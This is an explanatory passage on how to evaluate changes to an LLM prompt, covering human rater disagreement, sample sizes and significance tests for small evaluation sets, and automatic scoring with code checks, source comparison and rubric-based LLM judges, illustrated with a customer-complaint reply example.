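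Untrained readers did far worse in an older study. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a model (GPT-2 or GPT-3). Those who saw GPT-3's texts were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, and agreement among them was close to zero. Workers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes pointed to a human or a machine, and they commented on form nearly twice as often as on content. Guessing who wrote a text is different from judging its quality, but the result is a reason to be cautious about quick reading, since today's models write more fluently than GPT-3 did.

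Experts' agreement depends heavily on the criterion. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six doctors rate 300 answers to patients' questions, with three doctors rating each answer. When they rated whole answers, agreement was 0.74 on correctness, 0.71 on relevance and only 0.24 on whether the answer communicated risks. When they rated single sentences, agreement rose to about 0.9 on correctness but fell to about 0.3 on relevance, probably because a factual mistake appears in one sentence, whereas relevance depends on the whole answer. By the same logic, the complaint reader should check refund dates sentence by sentence but judge "responds to every request" on the whole reply.

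It can be hard to predict which criteria readers will disagree on. The three experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) agreed less about fluency (0.28) than about empathy (0.53).

### Slips, vague criteria and different values

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates "noise", such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from "signal", which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. A product team also needs to separate inattention from unclear guidelines, because a second look corrects a careless mistake but doesn't fix a vague criterion.

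Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, found a way to catch annotators' slips. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons without seeing who had written them, and did not accept 11% of their own. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the corresponding labels, so considerable disagreement remained even after people had corrected themselves. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted, but that figure is partly circular, because dropping what others reject is bound to raise agreement.

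Much of the remaining disagreement can come from loose instructions and differences of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large datasets of human comparisons between pairs of model responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, and an underspecified request in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a response, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. If two readers of complaint replies disagree because "helpful" doesn't specify how long a reply should be, the team can replace that word with a length limit.

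Other disagreements remain even when criteria are carefully defined. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented mental health messages from four models, including GPT-5. The psychiatrists had detailed scales and practised together for 90 minutes, but only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from the raters, who disagreed most about some of the most dangerous cases, including suicide and psychosis.

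One of the scales covered boundaries and disclaimers. Of the replies that one psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5 on this scale, another scored 96% as 2. In an interview, the strict psychiatrist explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

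Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no measurement can remove, but part of it looks easier to handle. All three psychiatrists could probably have agreed on whether a given reply said it came from an AI. They would still have disagreed about whether it should, but a company can decide that once, as policy, instead of leaving it to each reader. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies on scales named "Soothe" and "Reframe" and reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.69, so low agreement isn't inevitable in this field. Their sample was small, though, and the lower kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.85.

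The head of customer service could make the same kind of decision about apologies. Husain and Shankar would ideally have one domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", do the annotation. This makes the labels consistent, but they also reflect the expert's blind spots.

### Protecting the comparison from its readers

The team's 40 inputs give 80 replies, 40 from each version, and the way people read them can tilt the result.

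A reader who wrote version B may see the improvement she hopes for. To prevent this, a colleague can remove the version names before she reads, which is called *blinding*. In medicine, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares trials whose assessors knew which patients had received the treatment with trials whose assessors did not. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratios (the usual measure of effect) were about 36% more favourable to the treatment when assessors knew. An analysis that pooled objective and subjective outcomes found almost no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also reports exaggerated effects without blinding, with low to moderate certainty. Whether a reply is warm enough is a subjective judgement too, so knowing the version probably biases it as well. Blinding works less well if B's replies are recognisable, for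 instance because they are much longer.

The order in which replies are read can also affect their scores. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that university work tended to get lower marks and harsher comments the later a teacher graded it. Canvas lists students alphabetically by default, and The Hechinger Report estimates that students with surnames from U to Z lose about 0.6 points out of 100 as a result. In an experiment with 240 workers, described in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), the best of five items scored higher when it came late and the two worst scored lower, perhaps because people avoid extreme marks until they have seen the range. If the team reads all of A before B, it can't tell such effects from a real difference between the prompts. Shuffling the replies spreads these effects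 over both versions, though it doesn't make the reader more consistent.

Comparing two readers' labels for the same replies shows how much the result depends on who did the reading, though it cannot reveal faults that both miss. The readers must label the replies separately and discuss them only afterwards, because otherwise one may follow the other.

Written examples, such as one reply that just passes and one that just fails, help readers interpret a criterion the same way. They can also show that length doesn't determine whether a reply passes. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on surface cues such as length and merged separate criteria into a general impression. The evidence that examples help is modest. Clark and colleagues gave workers three practice texts with explanations, and accuracy on GPT-3's texts rose only to about 55%. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues'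 study still disagreed after practising together, which would make sense if they understood the scales but wanted different things from a reply.

### Whether human labels are a standard at all

Human labels can still serve as a standard for criteria like correctness, on which the doctors in Bologna and colleagues' study agreed closely. The disagreement among trained psychiatrists is a stronger reason to doubt labels for "shows good boundaries", and to doubt the value of checking an automated score against them.

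Averaging several readers' ratings can also improve reliability. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions on five scales. On four of them, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26, while the estimated reliability of averaged ratings was between 0.79 and 0.84. On the fifth, averaged ratings reached only 0.30. These figures are approximate because different experts rated different sessions. Averaging cancels random differences between readers, but Jafari and colleagues point out that when readers want different things, it can produce a score that none of them would defend.

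Readers also don't need to grade every reply correctly to compare two versions. In Rios and colleagues' study, the Italian describer never gave the top mark and tagged more than twice as many errors per AI description as the German describer. Both still rated the human-written descriptions highest, GPT-4o's second and those of the smaller Qwen models last. They rated descriptions in different languages, so this is only suggestive, but a strict and a lenient reader of complaint replies could disagree about dozens of verdicts and both find that version B is worse.

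This fails when the versions differ in something readers disagree about, such as how much a reply should apologise. Someone then has to decide whose preference the product should follow.

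## What does reading a few dozen outputs miss?

Even if the complaint team's reader spotted every unacceptable reply she read and never changed her standards, she could still miss faults, because she reads replies to only 40 complaints and customers will send thousands.

### The odds of meeting a rare fault

Say version B invents a returns deadline in 2% of its replies. A randomly chosen reply is free of this fault with probability 0.98, two replies are both free of it with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and so on. For a fault with frequency *f* and a sample of *n* replies:

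chance of meeting the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If *f* is 2% and *n* is 40, this probability is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. The perfect reader therefore has a 45% chance of never seeing an invented deadline. She would need to read 149 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Share of replies with the fault | Chance of meeting it in 10 replies | Chance in 40 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
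|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 2,995 |

A reader who sees a fault once may also assume it is a one-off. The chance of seeing at least two invented deadlines in 40 replies is 19%, but version B would produce about 40 invented deadlines on the team's log of 2,000 complaints.

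Finding no instance of the fault in 40 replies proves little, because its true rate could still be as high as about 7%. That figure comes from solving the same equation for a one-in-twenty chance of a clean sample, (1 − f)^40 = 0.05. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this upper limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the sample size. For 40 replies it gives 7.5%.

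Carter and Woolson also use the equation to plan a trial. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also took a protective treatment and none lost any hearing, the researchers could be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment was below 31%. By the same equation, the complaint team would need 149 replies without an invented deadline to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all replies contain one.

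*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. If 2% of replies contain an invented deadline and a reader notices only half of them, her chance of catching at least one in 40 replies falls from 55% to 33%, the same as for a perfect reader facing a 1% fault rate.

### Why hand-picked inputs void these figures

All of this assumes that the 40 complaints are a random sample of the complaints customers send. A set built by adding awkward cases one at a time doesn't meet that assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases the statistics of model evaluation on the same assumption, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

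Suppose version B invents deadlines only when a complaint contains two requests. These complaints make up a tenth of the mail, and a fifth of the replies to them have the fault, so 2% of all replies have it. Someone who reads the replies to 40 hand-picked complaints with one request each will never see the fault. If 20 of the 40 complaints have two requests, the reader has a 99% chance of seeing it. The formula gives 55% in both cases because it doesn't account for how the team chose its inputs.

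A clean result on a set of past failures is also partly guaranteed, because the developer changed the prompt until those particular replies passed.

Near-duplicates can also make a fault easier to miss. If the 40 complaints come from ten incidents, such as one courier strike or one faulty batch of kettles, replies about the same incident will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the set is no more informative than ten independent complaints, and the chance of seeing the 2% fault drops to 18%. Miller shows how to widen the margin of error for grouped questions. On one reading-comprehension test, with several questions about each passage, the corrected margin was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

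The team can avoid most of this by drawing 40 complaints at random from its log and keeping the hand-picked ones as a separate set.

### Telling a worse version from bad luck

Telling whether version B is worse than version A is harder than finding a common fault. The true rates of acceptable replies are 80% for A and 70% for B, but the team sees only samples, and the rates in those samples vary by chance.

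Statisticians usually summarise such a comparison with a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were in fact equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detection. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. Miller gives a formula for the number of inputs, which for these two conventions comes to:

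inputs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If each version answers a separate set of complaints, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.37. The difference is 0.1, so the team needs about 290 complaints for each version and has to read about 580 replies.

It can do better by giving both versions the same complaints. Some complaints are easy and others are hard, and when A and B answer different ones, B may simply draw more of the hard ones. With shared complaints, that source of luck largely cancels. This is a *paired* comparison. Suppose the verdicts on the two versions line up like this:

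| | B acceptable | B unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A acceptable** | 65% | 15% |
| **A unacceptable** | 5% | 15% |

B is worse than A on 15% of complaints and better on 5%, a net fall of ten points. The variance of the difference is now 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.1², or 0.19, so the formula gives about 150 shared complaints. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail verdicts, needs about 155 because its threshold uses the slightly larger variance (0.20) that would apply if the versions were equally good. The team then reads 310 replies, two for each complaint, instead of 580.

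The 15% and 5% are invented but plausible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared very large numbers of pairs of models on public benchmarks and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of a paired difference was close to the variance of one model's own score. For the complaint team, that would be between 0.16 and 0.21. Pairing helps less when two versions tend to fail on different inputs. If A's and B's verdicts were unrelated, B would be worse on 24% of complaints and better on 14%, the variance would return to 0.37, and testing both versions on the same complaints would gain nothing.

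McNemar's test uses only the complaints on which the two versions get different verdicts. If the versions are equally good, each of these complaints is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. On the team's 40 complaints, B is expected to be worse on six and better on two. Eight coin tosses give a split at least this uneven in 74 of the 256 possible sequences (p = 0.29), so chance alone could easily produce this result.

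The coin-toss version is called the *exact* test, and it is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its behaviour in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. Its false alarm rate may be as high as 5%, but was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, so the test missed real differences. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate stayed within 5% in every scenario. For the complaint team, mid-p lowers the p-value from 0.29 to 0.18, which is still too high to count as a detection.

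One of Fagerland and colleagues' medical examples also has eight changed cases. Of 21 children who received a stem cell transplant, seven developed over-sensitive airways and one stopped having them. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039. So if eight verdicts change between A and B, at least seven must change for the worse before the difference counts as a detection, even with the mid-p test, the better of the two.

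With 40 shared complaints and the true rates above, the team would detect the regression only about 17% of the time with the exact test and 26% with mid-p. B would get fewer acceptable replies than A in about nine samples out of ten. If the team must pick one version today and has no other reason to prefer either, it is sensible to choose the one that did better. But B would get fewer acceptable replies 43% of the time even if the two were equally good, so a lower count alone doesn't establish a regression.

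Forty inputs are enough to detect large differences. Fagerland and colleagues found that, averaged over a range of conditions, the mid-p test needed 24 pairs to reach 80% power for a 35-point difference, 43 for 25 points and 104 for 15 points. They caution against using these averages to plan a study, but the pattern supports Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 test cases, as long as the changes being tested have large effects. Most changes to a prompt that already works probably have smaller effects.

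### Eight prompts and twenty tickets

The problem grows when a developer compares many prompts at once. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this with a small language model that sorts customer support tickets into categories. The paper introduces evalstats, a free software package for analysing small evaluations. It deals mostly with LLM judges, but this experiment used human labels for the correct category.

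Arawjo wrote eight prompts and ran each on 120 tickets. One prompt was a bare instruction, another gave the model a persona, and others included worked examples. He treated the results on all 120 tickets as the truth. He then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random and checked what a developer who had labelled only those would conclude.

A developer who picked the prompt with the highest bar on a chart chose a suboptimal one in 43% of 5,000 draws. That is far better than picking at random, which would miss a single best prompt seven times in eight. But with eight prompts, a slightly worse one can rank first if it happens to do well on a few tickets. The 43% doesn't measure how much worse the chosen prompt was, and a developer who picks a close second loses little.

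Arawjo added standard error bars to the chart and checked whether they overlapped, which is a common practice, but the bars separated in only 0.1% of draws. A proper analysis, which guards against false alarms across all 28 possible pairs of the eight prompts, ruled out the worst prompt in just 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of draws, along with about two of the other seven. In 1,500 draws, the analysis never ruled out the prompt that was truly best.

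The jump from 3% to 97% may overstate how well a set of 80 tickets works, because such a set can contain two-thirds of the 120 tickets that defined the truth and so may resemble them more closely than 80 fresh tickets would. The experiment also used only one small model, on a task with an answer key. More generally, ruling out bad prompts takes far fewer examples than identifying the best one.

### Error bars for small sets

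A *confidence interval* gives a range for the true value. If a team computed a 95% interval from each of many fresh samples, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. *Coverage* is the share that actually do.

The textbook interval for a pass rate *p* on *n* inputs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Miller, who had large benchmarks in mind, recommends error bars based on this theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised tests have only tens or hundreds of items. In their simulations, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

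The failure is plainest at the extremes. If all 40 replies pass, *p* is 1, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the team had proved that version B never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which runs between:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 40 passes out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%, while the textbook interval has no width at all, running from 100% to 100%. For 28 out of 40, the two nearly agree, at 55% to 82% and 56% to 84%. The choice of method therefore matters mainly when the pass rate is near-perfect, as a team hopes it will be by release.

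Many developers use the *bootstrap* instead. A program draws 40 verdicts from the original 40, allowing repeats. It does this thousands of times and measures how much the average varies. Every draw comes from the original sample, so if no reply in that sample failed, none in the new samples will either, and the interval again has zero width.

Arawjo tested the bootstrap and its alternatives in large simulations and strongly advises against using it with fewer than 100 items. In the ticket experiment, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference in 88% of draws, and those from a refined version called BCa did so in only 82%. However, the evidence against the bootstrap is weaker than Arawjo's advice suggests. On artificial pass-or-fail data, coverage of paired differences was only 89% at 100 items, but that data deliberately included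 extreme cases, such as versions that almost never disagree. On samples from real benchmark results, coverage was 91% at 30 items and 95% at 80. There is little reason to use the bootstrap on 40 inputs, since the better methods take no more effort, but a team that has done so hasn't necessarily been badly misled.

Arawjo recommends these intervals for sets of 15 to 100 items:

| Type of score | One version's average | Difference between two versions on the same inputs |
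|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Normal-inverse-gamma |

A logit-t interval is calculated on a stretched scale so that it can't extend past the ends of the original one. A normal-inverse-gamma interval is Bayesian and starts from a weak assumption about the average and spread of the scores. Alongside these intervals, Arawjo recommends the mid-p McNemar test for pass-or-fail verdicts and, for other scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranked sizes of the differences. The evalstats software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

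The *Bonett–Price interval* suits the complaint team. It adds one to the number of complaints where B is worse, one to the number where B is better, and two to the total, then applies the textbook method. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired data, but in Arawjo's simulations Bonett–Price had better coverage in the worst cases and raised fewer false alarms. With six worse and two better out of 40, B's true rate of acceptable replies could be anywhere from 24 points lower than A's to 5 points higher. This range is more useful than "p = 0.18" because it shows that the team hasn't ruled out a severe regression. With 155 complaints and the expected split of 23 worse and 8 better, the range narrows to between 3 and 17 points lower.

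### When the same prompt gets a different verdict

A model's replies to the same complaint vary, so some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose that for one complaint in five, version A's reply is acceptable half the time. If the team ran version A twice on its 40 complaints, about four verdicts would differ between the runs. Several of the eight changes the team expects between A and B could therefore come from this variation rather than from the new prompt.

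A model's score can change a lot from one run to the next. *When Elo Lies* (2026) had models attempt the same programming contest problems three times and rated them on the scale that contests use for people. One model's rating fell from 1,832 in the first run to 1,483 in the third because it solved different problems each time. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, seldom prevents this. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most commercial providers either don't let customers set the seed or don't guarantee the same output when they do.

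Lowering the temperature to get steadier replies isn't a good fix either. Miller advises against it unless the product will run at that temperature, because otherwise the team is evaluating something customers won't use. A lower temperature can even make the average less certain. If a model is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another, a temperature of zero may turn these into 100% and 0%, which increases the spread between questions.

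The team could instead run each complaint several times and average the verdicts, but researchers give different impressions of how much this helps. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repeating them revealed little. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for a model's score by 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. Their formula shows why:

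variance of the score = (variance between inputs + variance between runs / number of runs) / number of inputs

More runs shrink only the second term, while more inputs shrink everything.

Wang found much larger gains from averaging. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. Either technique alone lowered this to 8 points, and both together lowered it to between 2 and 4. The findings are compatible because Zhou, Wen and colleagues' limit applies to a single model's score, where the varying difficulty of the problems causes most of the uncertainty. A paired comparison cancels much of that difficulty, so variation between runs accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty. Wang also found that run-to-run variation matters more at higher temperatures, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues used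 a low one. Both studies used problems that a program can mark, so neither shows how often a human verdict on a complaint reply would flip.

Programs can mark thousands of repeated answers, but the complaint team has to read each reply itself. A second reply to the same complaint takes about as long to judge as a reply to a new one, and the team has 2,000 complaints to choose from, so it should read one reply from each version to as many different complaints as it can. Repeats are still useful for checking whether a particular fault recurs. For example, if B does worse on a complaint about a kettle, the team can read a few more of B's replies to that complaint.

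Some researchers take a majority vote over several runs. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) compared three prompts for sorting 428 reports of software problems. It ran each prompt three times on each model and applied McNemar's test to the majority labels. Majority voting works for category labels, but three differently worded replies to a customer have no majority. A reader could judge each reply and take the majority verdict, but that would make the product look more consistent than it is, because the customer receives only one reply.

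### What reading costs at each release

The table shows roughly how much a team would have to read to detect a regression with 80% power. It assumes that reading a complaint and judging one reply takes two minutes, and that in a paired comparison B is better than A on about 5% of complaints (7.5% in the last row).

| True fall in acceptable replies | Shared complaints | Replies to read | Reading time |
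|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 35 | 70 | 2 hours |
| 80% to 70% | 155 | 310 | 10 hours |
| 80% to 75% | 625 | 1,250 | 42 hours |

The number of inputs needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as much reading. The team has time to label 200 replies, two for each of 100 complaints. That gives it about a 60% chance of detecting the fall from 80% to 70%. Adding a second reader to check the first would double the hours.

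There are few ways to reduce the reading. McNemar's test uses only the complaints where the two versions' replies get different verdicts, but the team has to read both replies to find those complaints. A program can skip identical outputs, but two open-ended replies to the same complaint are almost never identical. The team could halve the work by reusing last month's verdicts on version A and reading only B's replies, but this is risky if the reader's standards have changed or the provider has updated the model behind version A.

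The reading also has to be repeated each time someone changes the prompt. Ten hours is reasonable for one major release but unworkable for a developer who tries three new wordings in an afternoon. Comparing eight prompts on 80 complaints, the size at which Arawjo's analysis could reliably rule out the worst prompt, would mean reading 640 replies, or about 21 hours. For most changes, developers will read fewer replies and accept that they can't detect small regressions.

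Regressions that affect only one kind of complaint are even harder to catch. If a tenth of the mail is about kettles, a random sample of 40 has about four kettle complaints. If version B starts failing on 30% of kettle complaints, there is a 24% chance that all four replies will look fine, and the overall pass rate would fall by only three points.

### What forty outputs do show

Reading 40 random replies is a good way to find common faults. If a tenth of version B's replies ignore the customer's second request, the reader has a 99% chance of seeing this at least once and a 78% chance of seeing it at least three times, which is usually enough to recognise a pattern. Comparing both versions' replies to the same 40 complaints will also expose a large regression. If a broken prompt cut the share of acceptable replies from 80% to 50%, the team would expect B to be worse on 14 complaints and better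 on two. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

For some faults, one example is enough to justify action. If a single reply includes another customer's address, the team can act without a significance test. Wang makes a similar point about success: nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the event was so unlikely beforehand. Reading the reply may also reveal a fault the team had never thought to look for. Sample size calculations don't account for this benefit because they start from a fault that someone has already defined.

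## What can be scored automatically when there is no reference answer?

Once a reader has noticed a fault and written a criterion for it, a program can look for that fault in the replies to all 2,000 logged complaints. It can check each reply against a fixed rule, company documents, or a written criterion that another language model applies. None of these checks requires an ideal reply for comparison.

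One invented reply shows how these methods differ. A customer writes that her kettle began to leak three weeks after delivery. She doesn't want her money back, she would like the kettle repaired, and she asks whether she has to pay the postage. The company's rules allow refunds within 30 days and free repairs, postage included, within a year. Version B drafts this:

> We're so sorry about your kettle. We will refund £34.99 to your card within five working days.

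The reply is polite and breaks no rule, but it is unacceptable because she asked for a repair and got no answer about the postage.

### Code checks

A code check applies a fixed rule to the output, and sometimes to other data such as the order record, and returns pass or fail. The complaint team could check that a reply has fewer than 150 words, contains no leftover placeholder such as "[customer name]", and states the same amount as the order record. The kettle reply passes all three checks. Code checks cost almost nothing and always return the same result for the same text.

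*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of what developers want to check. The dataset contains 2,087 prompts that developers shared on a public site run by LangChain, which makes tools for language model products. It pairs these prompts with 12,623 criteria, about six each. The criteria fall into six types, which come from earlier interviews with 51 developers. Code can usually check whether an output has a set structure, picks from a fixed list, or keeps to a length. The other three types concern content, style and made-up statements, and often need a reader or a model to check them. Requirements on structure were especially common.

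GPT-4o wrote the criteria, although the abstract describes them as coming from developers. It proposed criteria for each prompt, added any it had missed, and removed those that were redundant or hard to check. When the researchers reviewed the lists for 200 prompts, they removed fewer than 0.2 criteria per list on average and added almost none. The dataset is therefore good evidence of what developers put in their prompts, but weaker evidence of what they would care about after reading the outputs, because reading them changes people's criteria. Only 18 of the prompts were for customer support.

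Code checks fail when a criterion depends on meaning. A program can check whether a summary has exactly three sentences, an example from Vir and colleagues, but not whether it is "specific", which they list as a bad criterion because it is vague. A list of banned words can reject acceptable outputs and miss bad ones. For example, a ban on "guarantee" rejects "we can't guarantee delivery by Friday" and accepts "it will definitely arrive on Friday".

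### Comparison with source material

Many outputs are supposed to be based on a source document, such as a report to summarise or a returns policy. One prompt in PROMPTEVALS, for instance, is to summarise a financial table using only the information in it. To check such an output, a program uses a language model to split it into separate claims and look for a passage in the source that supports or contradicts each one. The program then reports the share of supported claims and lists the others.

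The kettle reply contains two factual claims. The amount matches the order record, and the company's rules provide for refunds within five working days, so the reply scores 100%. If the second claim had been that the money would arrive "by tomorrow", the check would have flagged it.

As the perfect score shows, this method's main weakness is that it doesn't detect omissions. A summary can leave out the most important finding and still contain only supported claims. The method also depends on having the right source. If the system retrieves last year's returns policy, a reply that repeats the old deadline will pass. Splitting text into claims can also drop a condition, for example by turning "you can have a refund if the kettle is unused" into "you can have a refund". A reply with nine harmless facts and one invented deadline scores 90%, and that percentage doesn't show how serious the error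 is.

### A language model as judge

An LLM judge can assess whether a reply does what the customer asked. It takes a prompt that contains the criteria, the output and whatever else a person would need to judge it. For the complaint replies, the prompt could be:

> You will see a company's rules, an order record, a customer's complaint and a draft reply. Answer each question separately. First quote the words that decide the answer, then write "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
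>
> 1. Does the reply offer the remedy the customer asked for, if the rules allow it?
> 2. Does the reply respond to every request in the complaint?
> 3. Does the reply avoid promising anything the rules forbid?
>
> Do not reward length or politeness.

A script adds the four texts and sends everything to the judge. A correct response for the kettle reply would contain this:

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
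|---|---|---|
| 1. Remedy | She wants a repair, which the rules allow. The reply offers a refund. | No |
| 2. Every request | She asks about postage. The reply doesn't mention it. | No |
| 3. Rules | The rules allow refunds for 30 days, and delivery was three weeks ago. | Yes |

The script then reads the three answers and marks the reply as failed because at least one is "no". Letting the script combine the answers is safer than asking the model for an overall verdict, because the team knows exactly how the script reached the result.

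The judge quotes its evidence before giving a verdict so that the evidence can influence the verdict. The quotations also help a person check the result, though Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) caution in *Autorubric* that a model's explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and don't replace human review. Autorubric, a free software package for this kind of scoring, also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, so it doesn't have to guess when information is missing.

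Two papers from 2023 did much to establish the method. *G-Eval*, by Liu and colleagues, gave a model criteria and evaluation steps, and *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) credits it with matching human ratings of summaries more closely. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (recounted in Borgohain and Mariathas, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026). Zheng and colleagues also found biases in the judges, such as a preference for longer answers.

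Early judges usually gave a score out of five or ten. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, Liu and colleagues noticed that the scores tended to pile up on one number, such as 3 out of 5, even when the prompt asked for decimals. One remedy uses the probabilities that the model computes for each possible score before it writes one:

rating = sum of (probability of each score × that score) / sum of the probabilities

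In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) calculate a judge's rating by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 60%, 4 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 10%, its rating is 3.5 instead of 3.

### Rubrics made of yes-or-no items

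The judge prompt above is a small rubric. Recent benchmarks use much longer ones, with a separate list of items for each question. Rao and Callison-Burch's tests of systems that write research reports use 931 yes-or-no items across 65 questions.

Autorubric sends each item to the judge as a separate request, so that a good impression on one item doesn't spill over to the next. It then adds up weights:

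score = (weights of the items met) / (sum of all positive weights), kept between 0 and 1

Faults can have negative weights. If the complaint team gives 3 points for the right remedy, 2 for answering every request, and −5 for a forbidden promise, the kettle reply does none of these and scores 0. If the team instead gives 5 points for avoiding forbidden promises, the same reply scores 5 out of 10, or 50%. A weighted score can make a useless reply look mediocre, which is a good reason to report the items separately and require every essential one.

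*HealthBench*, published in 2025, applies the method to medicine. Doctors wrote criteria for chatbot replies to health questions, and a language model marks each criterion as met or not met. To test the marking, 186 doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on 34 of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 reached a *macro F1* of 0.709 against the doctors' verdicts. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is more informative than plain agreement here because a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the doctors' verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

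0.709 is well above a trivial strategy and well below perfect. The doctors disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases, so they are hardly a fixed standard. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect explained only about 3% of the variation, but it supports giving judges and human readers the order record and the rules along with the complaint.

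Other professional fields show similar agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, GPT-4.1's kappa with experts on rubric items was 0.605, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), LLM judges agreed with financial analysts on 85% of items, and the analysts agreed with one another on 81%. Verdicts on such items can also be very stable, as *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. These results are encouraging for criteria that experts have already broken into concrete items, but they are weak evidence of how well LLM judges would score a criterion such as "sounds sincere".

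The wording of the rubric affects agreement differently for different judges. Huynh and colleagues compared model and human scores for school essays by measuring how similarly two raters rank the same texts. On one essay question, GPT-4o's agreement with people about the quality of ideas was 0.46 when it scored all the criteria in one request, and 0.55 with separate requests, three example essays and more context. Llama 3.1, an open model, stayed at about 0.55 with the same changes, and on several other criteria it did slightly better with separate requests alone. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on chemistry answers, five marked examples raised a judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but introducing 32 new mistakes.

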